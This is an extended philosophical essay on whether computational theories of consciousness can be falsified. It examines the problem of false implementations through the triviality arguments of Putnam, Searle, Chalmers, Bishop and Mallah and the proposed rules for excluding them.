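# Can computationalism about consciousness be falsified? The problem of false implementations and the evidence that could settle it

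## What computationalism claims and what could count against it

Computationalism about consciousness is the view that some computations give rise to conscious experience in any physical system that carries them out. Many recent authors call it computational functionalism. "Experience" here means phenomenal consciousness, the fact that there is something it is like to be a creature. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) gives the taste of chocolate and the feeling of a scraped knee as standard examples.

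If a human brain is conscious because of some computation it carries out, then anything else that carries out the same computation is also conscious, whether it is a computer running a detailed simulation of that brain or a rock. Most people would consider the computer at least a candidate for consciousness and dismiss the rock, but it is harder to explain why. The computer has no neurons, only voltages in memory chips that its programmers interpret as membrane potentials and synaptic strengths. Similarly, somebody could invent an interpretation on which the motions of the rock's enormous number of atoms represent firing neurons. If the programmers' interpretation counts and the interpretation of the rock doesn't, there must be a rule that distinguishes them.

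Calling what a computer does a "simulation" doesn't settle whether it could be conscious either. Critics point out that simulated water makes nothing wet. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, reply that this conflates several relations. A machine externally simulates a brain when an observer interprets its states as standing for the brain's states. It implements the brain's computation when its physical states change as the computation requires, over the whole range of inputs. It duplicates the brain only if it also reproduces the brain's physical makeup. A weather model simulates a storm but produces no wind, because a storm needs moving air. Computationalists think consciousness depends only on the pattern of causes and effects, while biological naturalists think it needs properties of living systems, as a storm needs moving air.

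### Automata, mappings and implementation

A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a finite list of states and a rule for passing from one to the next. A simple example has two states, OFF and ON. The input "press" switches the machine to the other state, and "no press" leaves it where it is. The machine outputs "light" whenever a transition ends in ON and "dark" whenever one ends in OFF. In the notation of David Chalmers's *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012, written in 1993), the transition from OFF to ON is (OFF, press) → (ON, light). Four transitions of this form specify the whole machine. None of them requires electricity, so a lamp, a water valve or a clerk turning over a card could carry them out.

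The machine's input-output function pairs every possible input with its output, regardless of what happens inside. If this machine starts in OFF, its light is on after an odd number of presses and off after an even number. A different automaton, with four states, could count presses in a repeating cycle of four and light up on counts one and three. It would have the same input-output function but different inner workings. Campero and colleagues illustrate this with bubble sort and merge sort, which put the same jumbled list into the same order by different steps.

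They also observe that people use "computational functionalism" for two claims: that consciousness depends on which functions a system computes, and that it depends on the method by which the system computes them. If only the functions mattered, a giant lookup table that stored a brain's response to every possible input would be as conscious as that brain. Chalmers and most other philosophers who defend computationalism mean the second claim.

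A state can have parts, called substates. Two push-button lamps side by side form a system with four overall states: [ON, ON], [ON, OFF], [OFF, ON] and [OFF, OFF]. Chalmers calls an automaton with such states a combinatorial-state automaton. Its rule determines the next value of each substate from all the present substates and the inputs. Describing a brain this way might require one substate for every neuron, or more.

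The computation described so far is abstract. A mapping is a rule that assigns its states to the states of a physical system. For example, every position of the switch in which current flows might count as ON. A physical system implements a computation if it really carries that computation out. On Chalmers's definition, a system implements an automaton if some mapping meets this condition for every transition in the automaton's table: whenever the system is in a physical state that maps to the transition's starting state and receives the matching input, this reliably causes it to enter a state that maps to the transition's end state and to produce the matching output.

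The words "every" and "reliably causes" in that definition impose a counterfactual requirement: the system would also have made the right transitions from states it was never in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives an example of what happens without this requirement. As the morning sun warms a rock, its temperature rises from T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we map T and T+2 to 0, and T+1 and T+3 to 1, the rock passes through 0, 1, 0, 1. A machine that flips between 0 and 1 at each step, like the lamp when someone presses the button every time, goes through the same sequence. If implementation only required the states that actually occurred to match the machine's states, the rock would have carried out the machine's computation. The definition excludes the rock because being at temperature T doesn't reliably cause it to reach T+1. The sun caused the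 warming, and a rock at T in the evening might well have cooled.

A false implementation is a case that meets a proposed definition of implementation even though the system plainly does not carry out the computation. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite-state automaton. Philosophers call arguments like this triviality arguments.

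But an implementation can be unexpected without being false. Chalmers accepts that every physical system implements the automaton with a single state, and that most implement the two-state cycle under his stricter definition. Nobody thinks those computations suffice for a mind, so these implementations don't count against his view. It would be a problem for his view if the rock also implemented the computation of a brain.

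### Why the theory says nothing without a definition

Computationalists hold that the same computation can run on neurons, silicon or, in principle, water pipes, so an investigator can learn nothing directly from the material about whether a system is conscious. If consciousness instead required a particular protein, a chemist could look for the protein. We can apply the claim "whatever implements computation C is conscious" to an actual object only if we have an account of what it takes to implement C.

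Gamez argues in *Computation Theories of Consciousness* that a researcher who wants to find the computation that goes with consciousness must compare a conscious brain with an unconscious one and pick out the computations that only the conscious one executes. To identify the computations in either brain, the researcher needs a theory that maps physical states to computations. Gamez finds none of the existing theories convincing. He concludes that, until there is a convincing one, researchers should set computational theories of consciousness aside or reinterpret them as theories about physical processes.

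That verdict is harsh, but the need he identifies is real, and people friendlier to the view admit that the matter is open. Campero and colleagues say that nobody has precisely established what "computational organisation" means, so they roughly define it in terms of physical processes that handle information systematically. That definition is good enough for classifying objections, which is their purpose, but not for deciding whether the rock qualifies.

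### Identity, constitution or law of nature

Computationalists also disagree about how closely computation and experience are linked. On the strongest view, being in a conscious state is the same thing as implementing the right computation, just as being water is the same thing as being H2O. Putnam proposed something close to this in 1967, long before he turned against it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, he suggested that mental states, including pain, are machine states of an automaton with probabilistic transitions.

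On a looser version, the computation constitutes or grounds the experience. The two need not be the same property, but if the computation occurs, the experience must occur too. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) state their position in these terms, as a conditional: if computation constitutes consciousness, then the system must have that computation because of its own organisation, whatever labels an interpreter gives it.

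The loosest version of computationalism makes the link between computation and experience a law of nature. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, distinguishes the strength of the laws connecting matter and experience, which is whether they hold necessarily or only as a matter of fact, like the law of gravity, from their shape, which is what physical properties they involve. A computationalist can say that the laws involve computational properties and leave their strength open. The view is then compatible even with property dualism, on which experiences are something over and above the physical facts. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, describe how such laws could link the organisation of an artificial system to experience. The medical physicist Jacques Mallah (2014), in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of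 Computations*, allows for both strengths, writing that the computations give rise to mental states "either inevitably or due to natural laws".

Which objections apply depends on the version of computationalism. Many people can imagine a perfect functional copy of a person with no experience. If whatever is imaginable in this way is also possible, which is contested, the identity version is false. The law version survives because it allows that the laws could have been different. Chalmers compares it to relativity, which can't be refuted by describing an intelligible world where it fails. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, likewise notes that Chalmers's principle is consistent with worlds under other laws where functional duplicates differ in experience.

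Two systems in the actual world that ran the same computation in the same way but differed in experience would damage all three versions. Pistol (2026), in a conference talk against computationalism, distinguishes the claim that implementing the right computation is sufficient for consciousness from the claim that it is also necessary. A conscious creature that ran none of the relevant computations would refute only the claim of necessity, which computationalism as defined above does not make.

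### Two neighbouring views

Functionalism is the broader thesis that mental states owe their identity to their causal roles. Schwitzgebel, in *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism*, points out that a functionalist need not be a computationalist. She can insist that the causal role of pain includes real screaming and real avoidance, just as an oven has to cook an actual turkey. For the computationalist, it is enough that the inputs and outputs stand in the right abstract relations. (Someone who adds that the computation must be digital has taken on a further commitment, which computationalism doesn't require.)

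More often, people confuse computationalism with the claim that computation explains cognition. Chalmers distinguishes the thesis of computational sufficiency, that the right computation is enough for having a mind, from the thesis of computational explanation, that computation is a general framework for explaining thought and behaviour. One can believe that the visual system literally computes depth from the difference between two retinal images and still hold that the experience of depth comes from something in the brain's chemistry. Chalmers thinks causal roles define states such as belief and learning, so a computation that reproduces the roles reproduces the states. He doesn't think causal roles define experiences, so he argues separately that the right computation is enough for those. The success of computational models in psychology, however complete, is therefore weak evidence about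 consciousness.

The same caution applies to arguments from physics. Chandaria and colleagues list the conditions for getting from computable physics to minds in silicon. The brain's relevant dynamics must be computable in principle, the simulation must be feasible on hardware someone could build, and it must preserve whatever functional organisation mental states depend on. Most of the dispute about consciousness concerns the last condition, and no theorem about computability establishes that it is met.

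### How the theory could fail

Critics of computationalism do not always make clear how they think it fails. One possible charge is that it is empty. If there is no fact about which systems implement which computations, or none that anybody can state, then the claim that "some computations give rise to consciousness" has no definite content and cannot yet be tested.

The theory might instead make a definite claim that nobody can accept. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) points out that if a rock implements every automaton, and some automaton suffices for a mind like ours, then the rock has a mind like ours. We would then have to accept an extreme panpsychism, with minds in practically everything, or give up computational sufficiency.

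Observation might also contradict computationalism. Scientists falsify a theory by deriving a prediction from it and finding that the prediction is false. But few theories yield predictions without auxiliary assumptions, such as assumptions about instruments, and when a prediction fails, one of these may be wrong instead of the theory. For example, a computationalist might claim that computation C suffices for pain. Suppose a neuroscientist finds C running in the brain of a patient under anaesthetic, and the patient wakes and reports having felt nothing. This refutes the claim only if the brain really implemented C, the recordings picked out the right physical states, and the patient felt no pain, as opposed to feeling it and forgetting. The computationalist may reject any of these assumptions. Doing so is reasonable when there is independent reason to doubt the assumption, but much less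 so when the only reason is to save the theory.

The problem of false implementations threatens to leave computationalism either without definite content or with unacceptable consequences. It doesn't involve a failed prediction, since both sides assume that rocks lack human minds and nobody has discovered this by examining one. Computationalism has no definite content unless it defines "implementation", but defining it by mappings alone implies that rocks think and leads to what Ma and Kanai call "a triviality position". If everything implements everything, then an anaesthetised brain also implements whatever a waking brain does, and the theory can't distinguish between the two, which is the difference it most needs to explain.

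Whether this is a fault in computationalism or in a particular definition of implementation depends on whether a better definition exists. Mallah thinks he can supply one, but says that if nobody finds a way to exclude false implementations, they are enough to "invalidate computationalism".

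## The argument that every object runs every program

Hilary Putnam did more than anyone else in the 1960s to establish the computational view of the mind, and he also wrote the best-known argument against it. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, he presented a theorem that every ordinary open system realises every abstract finite automaton. "Realises" is his word for "implements", and an open system is one that its surroundings can affect, which includes all everyday objects.

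Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, present Putnam's appendix as a consequence of his own earlier idea that creatures with very different bodies can share a mental state, much as one program can run on many kinds of hardware. By 1988 he thought this idea was too permissive. If the material makes no difference, those who accept the idea have to explain why a rock doesn't have mental states too.

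### Putnam's proof

Putnam makes two assumptions about physics. The first, the Principle of Noncyclical Behaviour, is that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state at two different times. He reasons that electromagnetic and gravitational radiation from natural clocks reaches every object, so its exact state keeps changing. Chalmers accepts this for the sake of argument, though he notes that signals from several sources might cancel out. Even if some objects did repeat a state, the theorem would still cover all those that don't. The second assumption, the Principle of Physical Continuity, is that physical fields vary smoothly. It plays only a small part, in the step about causation below.

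A rock passes through a great many exact states during each of the seven minutes between 12:00 and 12:07. We can group the states from the first minute and call the group s1, then do the same for the other minutes to get s2 through s7. Since no exact state ever recurs, the seven groups don't overlap, and the rock's state at any moment belongs to exactly one of them.

The next step is to choose an automaton. Putnam's has no inputs and two states, A and B, each of which leads to the other. If it starts in A, its first seven states must be A B A B A B A.

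The last step is to define two new physical states of the rock. It is in state a whenever it is in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and in state b whenever it is in s2, s4 or s6. Philosophers call either-or states like these disjunctions. If we map a to A and b to B, the rock goes through the automaton's states in the right order.

| Minute beginning | State of the rock | Two-state automaton | Three-state automaton |
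|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s1 | A | P |
| 12:01 | s2 | B | Q |
| 12:02 | s3 | A | R |
| 12:03 | s4 | B | P |
| 12:04 | s5 | A | Q |
| 12:05 | s6 | B | R |
| 12:06 | s7 | A | P |

The argument depends little on Putnam's choice of example. The right-hand column shows an automaton that cycles through P, Q and R, where P is "s1 or s4 or s7", Q is "s2 or s5" and R is "s3 or s6". The same rock runs both automata during the same seven minutes. We can do this for any other automaton without inputs by listing its states in order, writing the rock's states beside them, and joining with "or" the rock states that fall next to the same letter.

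Putnam saw that matching the sequence isn't enough, because in a real implementation each state causes the next. So he imagined a mathematically omniscient being who knows that the rock is in state a at some instant, knows the conditions at its boundary, and can work out its exact physical state from these. Given the later boundary conditions and the laws of nature, the being can then predict that the rock will enter state b at the required time. Putnam concluded that being in a causes the rock to enter b.

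Many people's first objection is that "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" isn't a real state of anything. Chalmers doesn't rely on this objection, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support it. Ordinary computers use disjunctions too. Mark Bishop's example in *Mechanical Bodies; Mythical Minds* (2004) is RS-232, an old standard for connecting equipment, which counts any voltage from −15 to −3 as TRUE and any from +3 to +15 as FALSE. TRUE is therefore itself a disjunction of voltages. But the voltages in each range lie next to one another on a scale, while s1 and s3 need have nothing in common apart from the letter we gave them. That difference seems to matter, but a critic of Putnam would have to turn it into a rule for separating natural states from unnatural ones.

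### Searle's wall

John Searle reached a similar conclusion with a much simpler argument in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association. He said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of the wall's molecules has the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

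Searle compared computers with carburettors to argue that every object runs every program. Manufacturers can make carburettors of brass or steel, but nobody could make one out of pigeons, because a carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect. A computer only needs states that we can treat as 0s and 1s, with the right transitions between them, and one cognitive scientist had suggested that trained pigeons would do. He thought that if this is why a program can run on silicon or pigeons, it can run on anything.

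This is more an assertion than a proof. Paul Schweizer (2019) notes in *Computation in Physical Systems: A Normative Mapping Account* that Jack Copeland later proved what he called "Searle's theorem", then rejected the loose definition of implementation on which the proof depends. Searle himself thought that a tighter definition that mentioned causal relations among program states could probably exclude the wall. He cared more about the claim that computation is only in an observer's description of the physics, never in the physics itself, and he thought no tighter definition would answer that claim.

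### A clock and a dial

The counterfactual requirement, that a system would also have made the right transitions from states it was never in, seems to defeat Putnam's rock example. Chalmers finds that the rock fails in two ways. The first concerns the transitions that did occur. If somebody had picked the rock up at 12:03, it might have gone into a state outside all seven, so being in state a doesn't reliably lead to state b. Putnam's omniscient being could predict the transition only because it already knew what the surroundings would do in the following minute, information that isn't part of the rock's state.

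The other failure concerns transitions that did not occur during the run. Putnam's automaton visits both of its states, but suppose its table also included a state C, never reached in the run, that leads to D. The proof does not identify which states of the rock count as C, and it gives no reason to think that a rock in one of them would move on to D. In Chalmers's terms, the rock has matched a trace of the automaton, which is the list of states from a single run, but has not implemented the automaton.

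Putnam had been wary of counterfactuals. On a well-known account of causation, "a caused b" means roughly that b would not have happened without a, and judging this requires comparing how similar various possible worlds are. He thought such comparisons were vaguer than the notion they were meant to explain. But the requirement here involves no such comparison. It is only that b follows whenever the system is in a, however it got there, which is what we ask of any law.

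Chalmers then repaired the argument he had just refuted. An object implements every automaton without inputs, and satisfies the counterfactual conditions too, if it contains a clock and a dial. A clock is a part that reliably passes through a series of distinct states whatever happens around it. A dial is a part that can be in any of several positions and stays where it is put.

Suppose the automaton has four states, and its rule is that A leads to B, B leads to A, C leads to A, and D leads to itself. The dial has three positions and sits at 1 during the actual run. The first row of the mapping starts with A and follows the rule. That row never reaches C or D, so the second row starts with C and the third with D, and both follow the same rule.

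| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 (the actual run) | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | A | B | A |
| Dial at 3 | D | D | D | D |

As before, each letter stands for a disjunction. The object is in state B, for example, if the dial is at 1 and the clock at 2 or 4, or if the dial is at 2 and the clock at 3. From any cell in the table except those in the last column, one tick of the clock moves the object one cell to the right, where the letter is the one the rule requires. These transitions are reliable because nothing disturbs the clock. The states that the object never visits have transitions too. If the dial had been at 2 when the clock started, the object would have gone from C to A. The last column needs a fifth tick, the fifth column would need a sixth, and so on, so Chalmers assumes a clock that never runs out. He thinks most continuous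 systems probably contain one.

Such clocks and dials are easy to find. Chalmers suggests that patterns of radioactive decay might serve as the clock and marks on a rock as the dial, and Bishop suggests a scratch on a teacup. A scratched and faintly radioactive rock would therefore implement every automaton without inputs, even under the definition Chalmers wrote to rule out such implementations.

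He isn't troubled by it, because he thinks such automata are too simple to describe a mind. Without inputs, an automaton can only go through a fixed sequence of states until it starts repeating, whereas a person's next state depends on what happens to her. Like the automaton, a videotape of somebody's life follows a fixed sequence, and it has no thoughts, since nothing that happens in front of the screen can change what it plays.

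### What inputs and outputs add

An automaton with inputs can follow more than one sequence of states. Putnam accepted that his theorem doesn't extend to such automata as it stands, because we can't call just anything an input or an output. For example, a clever mapping can't make a rock hold a conversation if it never answers a question. He fell back on the weaker claim that any system with the right input-output function implements every automaton that has that function.

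This would still damage functionalism. Suppose one machine outputs 0 for any number, and a second tests whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. On Putnam's claim, the first machine also implements the second machine's program. If so, a theory that ties the mind to inner organisation ties it only to behaviour. As Putnam put it, functionalism implies behaviourism, the view that most functionalists had wanted to get away from.

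His construction again covers only a single run. Worse, an object driven by a clock goes through the same states whatever anyone does to it, so it can't have the branches. But Chalmers fixed this too by giving the system an input memory, a part that ends up in a different state for every possible series of inputs.

The push-button lamp, for example, has the same input-output function as the automaton that counts presses in a cycle of four. If a strip of paper attached to the lamp records every input, we can map every record with 0, 4, 8 and so on presses to count zero, every record with 1, 5, 9 and so on to count one, and likewise for two and three. Each press then moves the system to the next count, the count stays the same when there is no press, and the light matches the automaton's output. This holds for every series of inputs, including ones that never occur. So the lamp with its strip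 of paper implements the four-state counter, although the strip has no effect on the light.

(If some states of the automaton can't be reached from the starting state, the system needs a dial as well.)

If having a mind depends on implementing the right automaton of this kind, the result strangely implies that two people who behave alike in all circumstances are mentally alike, provided that each carries a video camera to record inputs and a dial in a pocket. Chalmers gives a second argument for this conclusion that doesn't require the camera. A theorem about finite automata implies that any two with the same input-output function both implement a common, simpler one. If only the simplest automaton that produces the behaviour matters, and the rest is implementation detail, then behaviour alone determines the mind. He concludes that automata whose states have no parts are the wrong basis for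 a theory of mind, and turns to structured automata, whose states are made up of substates.

Peter Godfrey-Smith tried to extend the argument to systems with inputs and outputs. In *Online Papers*, he summarises his 2009 article as a dilemma in which functional description either applies trivially to any complex system or "amounts to no more than behavioral description". In outline, he divides a creature into a control system and a layer of transducers, the parts such as eyes and muscles that connect it to the world. Somebody who loses her eyes, or gets artificial ones, still has a mind, so functionalists usually treat the details of this layer as inessential. A bucket of water has an enormous number of internal states, and we can conceive of a transducer layer that would turn speech into disturbances of the water and the resulting motions back into speech, so that the whole system behaved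 like a person. A Putnam-style mapping would then give the water the right inner states. Removing the layer changes only what was supposed to be inessential. A functionalist who says the bucket lacks a mind because it lacks the transducers seems to have returned to behaviourism.

We may reasonably suspect that such transducers would have to do all the thinking themselves, since they could read a person's answers off the water only if they already encoded what the person would say. But a functionalist who gives this answer has to specify which kinds of interface are allowed and which kinds of inner state count, and both are facts about physical make-up. Godfrey-Smith similarly concludes that functionalists can resist the argument, but only by giving up some of the independence from physical detail that they usually claim for functional descriptions.

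The difficulty has since reappeared in research on artificial neural networks, where people try to establish which algorithm a trained network is running. They match the algorithm's variables to features of the network's activity, then alter those features and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. This causal test is much more demanding than matching sequences. Yet *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that, under minimal conditions and with no limits on the mapping, every neural network implements every algorithm.

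### Dancing with pixies

Putnam's method is much harder to apply to structured automata, because a rock-like object that implemented one with all its counterfactuals would soon have to be larger than the universe. Bishop's 2002 chapter *Dancing with Pixies* avoids this problem by claiming only that the rock implements, over a limited period, the trace of one program as it runs on one particular series of inputs, rather than the whole automaton. Bishop argues that this is all a critic needs where experience is concerned.

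His illustration is a machine that Alan Turing described, a wheel that moves to the next of three positions every second unless somebody applies a brake. Since the brake can be on or off, the wheel has two possible next positions each second. But if we know that it started in position 1 and that the brake was off, off, on, off, the only possible sequence is 1, 2, 3, 3, 1. Five successive states of a rock, s1 to s5, match this sequence if we let position 1 be "s1 or s5", position 2 be s2, and position 3 be "s3 or s4". A robot's computer is a much larger machine of the same kind. Once we fix what its sensors received between switching on and switching off, it too has only one possible sequence of states.

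The argument is a reductio: it assumes computationalism and derives something unbelievable. In numbered steps:

1. A robot has experiences over some period purely because its computer runs a certain program on the inputs it receives.
2. Those experiences depend only on the series of computational states that the computer actually goes through. The hardware makes no difference, and neither do states that it never enters.
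3. With the inputs fixed, that series is a single line without branches.
4. Every open physical system goes through a line of distinct states in the same period, and Putnam's mapping matches them to the computer's.
5. So every open physical system has the robot's experiences.
6. But it is not credible that experience is everywhere.
7. So premise 1 is false.

The conclusion in step 5 is stranger than most forms of panpsychism. A panpsychist might say that a rock has some faint feeling, but here the rock has all of the robot's experiences and, at the same time, those of every other program that suffices for experience. Bishop calls these ubiquitous minds "pixies".

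Bishop answers the complaint that we can construct the mapping only after we know what the robot did. He proposes running the robot again from the same starting state with the same inputs. We would then know what it was going to do and could write the mapping down first, and he finds it hard to believe that our knowledge would change what the robot feels. Peter Fletcher, a lecturer in computing, objected that an automaton that recognises the sentences of a language must do more than go through the right states for one sentence, because recognition also depends on what it would have done with others. Bishop agrees that recognition is an ability and so concerns a range of cases, but he denies that experience is like that, because a pain happens at a particular time.

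Bishop uses the argument to reject premise 1, which Searle also rejects. Bishop and Nasuto locate consciousness in the physical organisation of living, self-maintaining systems. They allow that an artificial system might be conscious, but not because of the program it runs. They think the pixies point to a deeper failure, since a theory that doesn't distinguish a conscious being from a rock hasn't explained consciousness.

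Schweizer takes the less common position of accepting premise 4 and the loose definition behind it. He thinks computer scientists are right to want a notion of computation that they can apply to anything they find useful. He remarks that nobody thinks Putnam's theorem is a problem for electrical engineering. In his view, it isn't a problem for any scientifically plausible computational theory of mind either, and the version it does refute was not worth holding. So he gives up the kind of claim made in premise 1 with little regret and keeps computational explanation.

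A few people accept step 5 and reject premise 6. The roboticist Hans Moravec took roughly this position in the late 1990s, when he wrote that under the right interpretation the jostling of atoms in a rock can count as the workings of a self-aware mind. The position is consistent. Premise 6 rests on how implausible the conclusion seems, and Bishop supports it only by saying that panpsychism fits poorly with our scientific picture of the physical world. But the conclusion is hard to accept, and someone who wants to keep premise 1 could reject a different premise instead.

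Most computationalists reject premise 2. Chalmers holds that what a system computes depends partly on what it would have done with other inputs, so a rock that matches one trace hasn't run the program. Kanai and Ma make the point in terms of interventions. If we changed the state of the rock that stands for one of the mind's variables, the rest of the rock would not adjust as the mind would. In their companion paper, Ma and Kanai accept that someone could define "computation" by formal mapping, but they say consciousness would then require more than computation in that sense.

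I think this is the right premise for a computationalist to deny, but denying it leaves two problems. First, the robot's experience now seems to depend on things that never happen, which Bishop regards as a hidden form of dualism. Second, denying the premise doesn't rule out every false implementation. The lamp with its strip of paper responds correctly to every possible series of presses, so it still qualifies as keeping a count, even though the count plays no part in what it does.

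## Rules that exclude false implementations

The lamp with its strip of paper qualifies as a four-state counter because each state of the counter is a bare label, and we may group any records on the strip under that label. To fix this, Chalmers uses combinatorial-state automata, whose states are lists of substates, and requires that the substates correspond to separate parts of the object.

### One region for each substate

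On Chalmers's definition, an object implements such an automaton if we can divide the object into separate regions of space, one for each substate, and map the physical states of each region to the values of its substate so that the object's transitions match the automaton's. They must match for every combination of substates and inputs in the automaton's table, including combinations that never occur.

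An object with a clock that always ticks on and a dial that stays put can't meet this condition. In the earlier example, A led to B, B and C led to A, and D led to itself. If we write A as 00, B as 01, C as 10 and D as 11, the left bit becomes 1 only if both bits were 1, and the right bit becomes 1 only if the two bits were the same.

Suppose the clock supplies the left bit and the dial supplies the right bit. The dial never moves, so the right bit can't change, but 00 has to become 01. Now suppose each bit has its own clock and dial, and take any state of the left-hand region that is labeled 1. The region's next bit doesn't depend on anything in the right-hand region. But it has to match the current right bit, which could be 0 or 1 because the right-hand dial could have been in either position. No choice of labels can meet this requirement. Chalmers shows that adding an input memory to each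 region doesn't help, because each region's record grows in the same way regardless of what the other regions contain. The regions have to affect one another to get the transitions right.

The requirement that the parts of a state occupy separate regions accounts for nearly all of the definition's power to exclude false implementations. Sprevak (2012) points out in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* that writing a state as a list doesn't exclude any by itself, because we can code any list as a single number. For example, the list [2, 1, 3] becomes 2² × 3¹ × 5³ = 1,500, and factorising that number recovers the list. A machine with such numbers for states is an ordinary finite-state automaton, which a clock and dial can implement. Chalmers agrees that without some independence rule his definition would reduce to the old one. He chose separate regions because that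 was the easiest rule to state.

### Copies in every region

Chalmers found that his definition still lets in some false implementations. For example, an object could have three regions that contain the strings a, b and c. It receives an input I, and at the next step every region contains the string abcI. The object only copies strings, but each region now has a complete record of the input and what all three regions contained. We can therefore work out from the record which value the automaton's rule requires for that region's substate, and map the record to that value.

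If the left-hand region contained 1 and the right-hand region contained 0, both would contain "10" a step later. The two-bit rule above turns 10 into 00, so we map "10" to 0 in both regions. If the right-hand region had contained 1 instead, both records would have been "11", which we would map to 1 in both regions. The object therefore meets the counterfactual requirement without calculating anything, because each substate has its own region and every possible combination has the right successor.

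Such an object with three regions must triple in size at every step, so after 100 steps its strings are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times longer than at the start. Chalmers argues that every false implementation of this kind must grow similarly, because each region must hold information about all the others. An automaton that described a brain would have far more than three substates, so an object that falsely implemented it would reach the limits of the universe within the equivalent of a fraction of a second of the brain's life. He concludes that no realistic object could qualify in this way.

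The mere possibility of the giant copier matters less if computationalism takes the link between computation and experience to be a law of nature, because a system that could never exist is no exception to such a law. But if the link holds in every possible world, the copier has a mind in any world that contains it. Chalmers considers accepting that such a large system contains every computation, as Borges's imaginary library contains every book, but on reflection he thinks it lacks the right causal structure. He suggests requiring that a uniform mechanism underlie each transition, or that each state be causally relevant to what follows. In 1996 he couldn't see how to make either idea precise, and he left the problem to others.

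### A scale that tests for primes

Mallah took up the problem and thinks it much more pressing than Chalmers did, because even a weighing scale has the same fault. Suppose a scale has separate spots for three weights, of 1, 2 and 4 units. The pointer shows the total, a whole number from 0 to 7. Each combination of weights has a different total, so anyone who sees the pointer can work out which weights are on the scale.

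We can treat each weight as a bit, 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. In the order 4, 2, 1, the three bits form a binary number, and the pointer shows the same number. The answer needs one more substate, so we map the pointer to 1 ("prime") when it reads 2, 3, 5 or 7 and to 0 ("not prime") otherwise. Under this mapping, the scale tests whether numbers up to 7 are prime. The weights and the pointer are in different regions of space, and every combination of weights reliably causes the right answer, so the scale meets every condition in the combinatorial-state definition.

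We can also let the *absence* of a weight stand for 1. The last two columns of the table use this code for the weights of 4 and 1, and the original code for the weight of 2.

| Weights on the scale | Pointer | Number, if presence means 1 | Prime? | Number, with 4 and 1 reversed | Prime? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | no | 5 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | no | 4 | no |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | yes | 7 | yes |
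| 2, 1 | 3 | 3 | yes | 6 | no |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | no | 1 | no |
| 4, 1 | 5 | 5 | yes | 0 | no |
| 4, 2 | 6 | 6 | no | 3 | yes |
| 4, 2, 1 | 7 | 7 | yes | 2 | yes |

Under the reversed code, an empty scale counts as computing that 5 is prime. Mallah's example has eight bits. If we reverse the code for the weights of 16 and 1, so that a missing weight stands for the digit 1, the empty scale represents 00010001, which is binary for 17, and its motionless pointer represents the answer that 17 is prime.

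The small scale implements every function that turns three bits into one, not just the test for primes, and it implements them all at once. Its pointer has eight positions, and we can map each of them to 0 or 1, which makes 256 possible mappings, one for each of the 256 functions. The scale itself only adds. The classification of the totals as prime or not prime is entirely in our labels, and we had to know the primes to write them. Mallah's earlier blog post *The Putnam-Searle-Chalmers Theorem* (2011) describes the same fault in clocks and dials, where the mapping contains all the complicated behaviour and the object contains none of it.

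The scale is a better counterexample than the copying system because anyone could buy one, but it is no closer to having a mind. As Mallah acknowledges, its computation has only two moments, before and after the pointer settles. The exponential growth in size also returns when we add weights, since each must be twice as heavy as the last. If the lightest of fifty weights were one gram, the heaviest would be over 500 million tonnes. So the scale doesn't refute Chalmers's assurance that no realistic object falsely implements a brain, but it does show that his definition gives the wrong answer about ordinary objects. Computationalists who rely on a definition to decide which systems are conscious therefore have reason to want one that classifies ordinary objects correctly.

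A genuine computer also doesn't need separate regions. Sprevak gives the example of AM radio, in which signals at different frequencies pass through the same space without mixing. A machine could store a different bit at each frequency. Some early computers stored data as pulses travelling through a tube of mercury, all passing through the same places and distinguished only by their timing. Chalmers himself mentions virtual memory, where a computer moves data between locations and keeps track of it with a pointer.

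Mallah adds that location does not belong in the definition. Nobody would define what a system computes in terms of its energy, and he sees no better reason to include space. He allows time, since a computation depends on what follows from a starting state. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, large objects have fairly definite positions only relative to one another, so the parts of a computer might overlap in the overall quantum state, though the computer would presumably still find primes.

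### Mallah's two rules

All the false mappings above rely on a physical state that carries much more information than the bit it stands for. Anyone who reads the scale's pointer learns the whole number and can then label the pointer with any fact about that number. Mallah therefore limits the information that the physical state behind a substate may carry. His condition, basic independence, has two rules, which we can call the past rule and the present rule.

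- The past rule: take the physical states that map to a substate's current value, together with full knowledge of how the system behaves over time. It must be impossible to find out from these the previous value of any substate that controlled the current value, except where the current formal value by itself provides enough information.
- The present rule: the physical variables that map to one substate must not reveal the values of the other substates at the same time.

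The formal value is the 0 or 1 itself, not the voltage or pointer position that represents it. The past rule needs its exception because the history of some bits can be inferred from their value. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs were 1, so an output of 1 shows what the inputs were. The rule allows this inference because the bit alone is enough to make it.

In an ordinary logic circuit, a high voltage on a wire stands for 1 and a low voltage for 0. If the output wire of an AND gate is at a low voltage, at least one input was 0, but a person who measures only that voltage can't tell which. She knows as much as someone who has only been told that the bit is 0. She also can't infer the voltage on an unconnected wire from her measurement. The circuit therefore satisfies both rules and counts as carrying out its computation.

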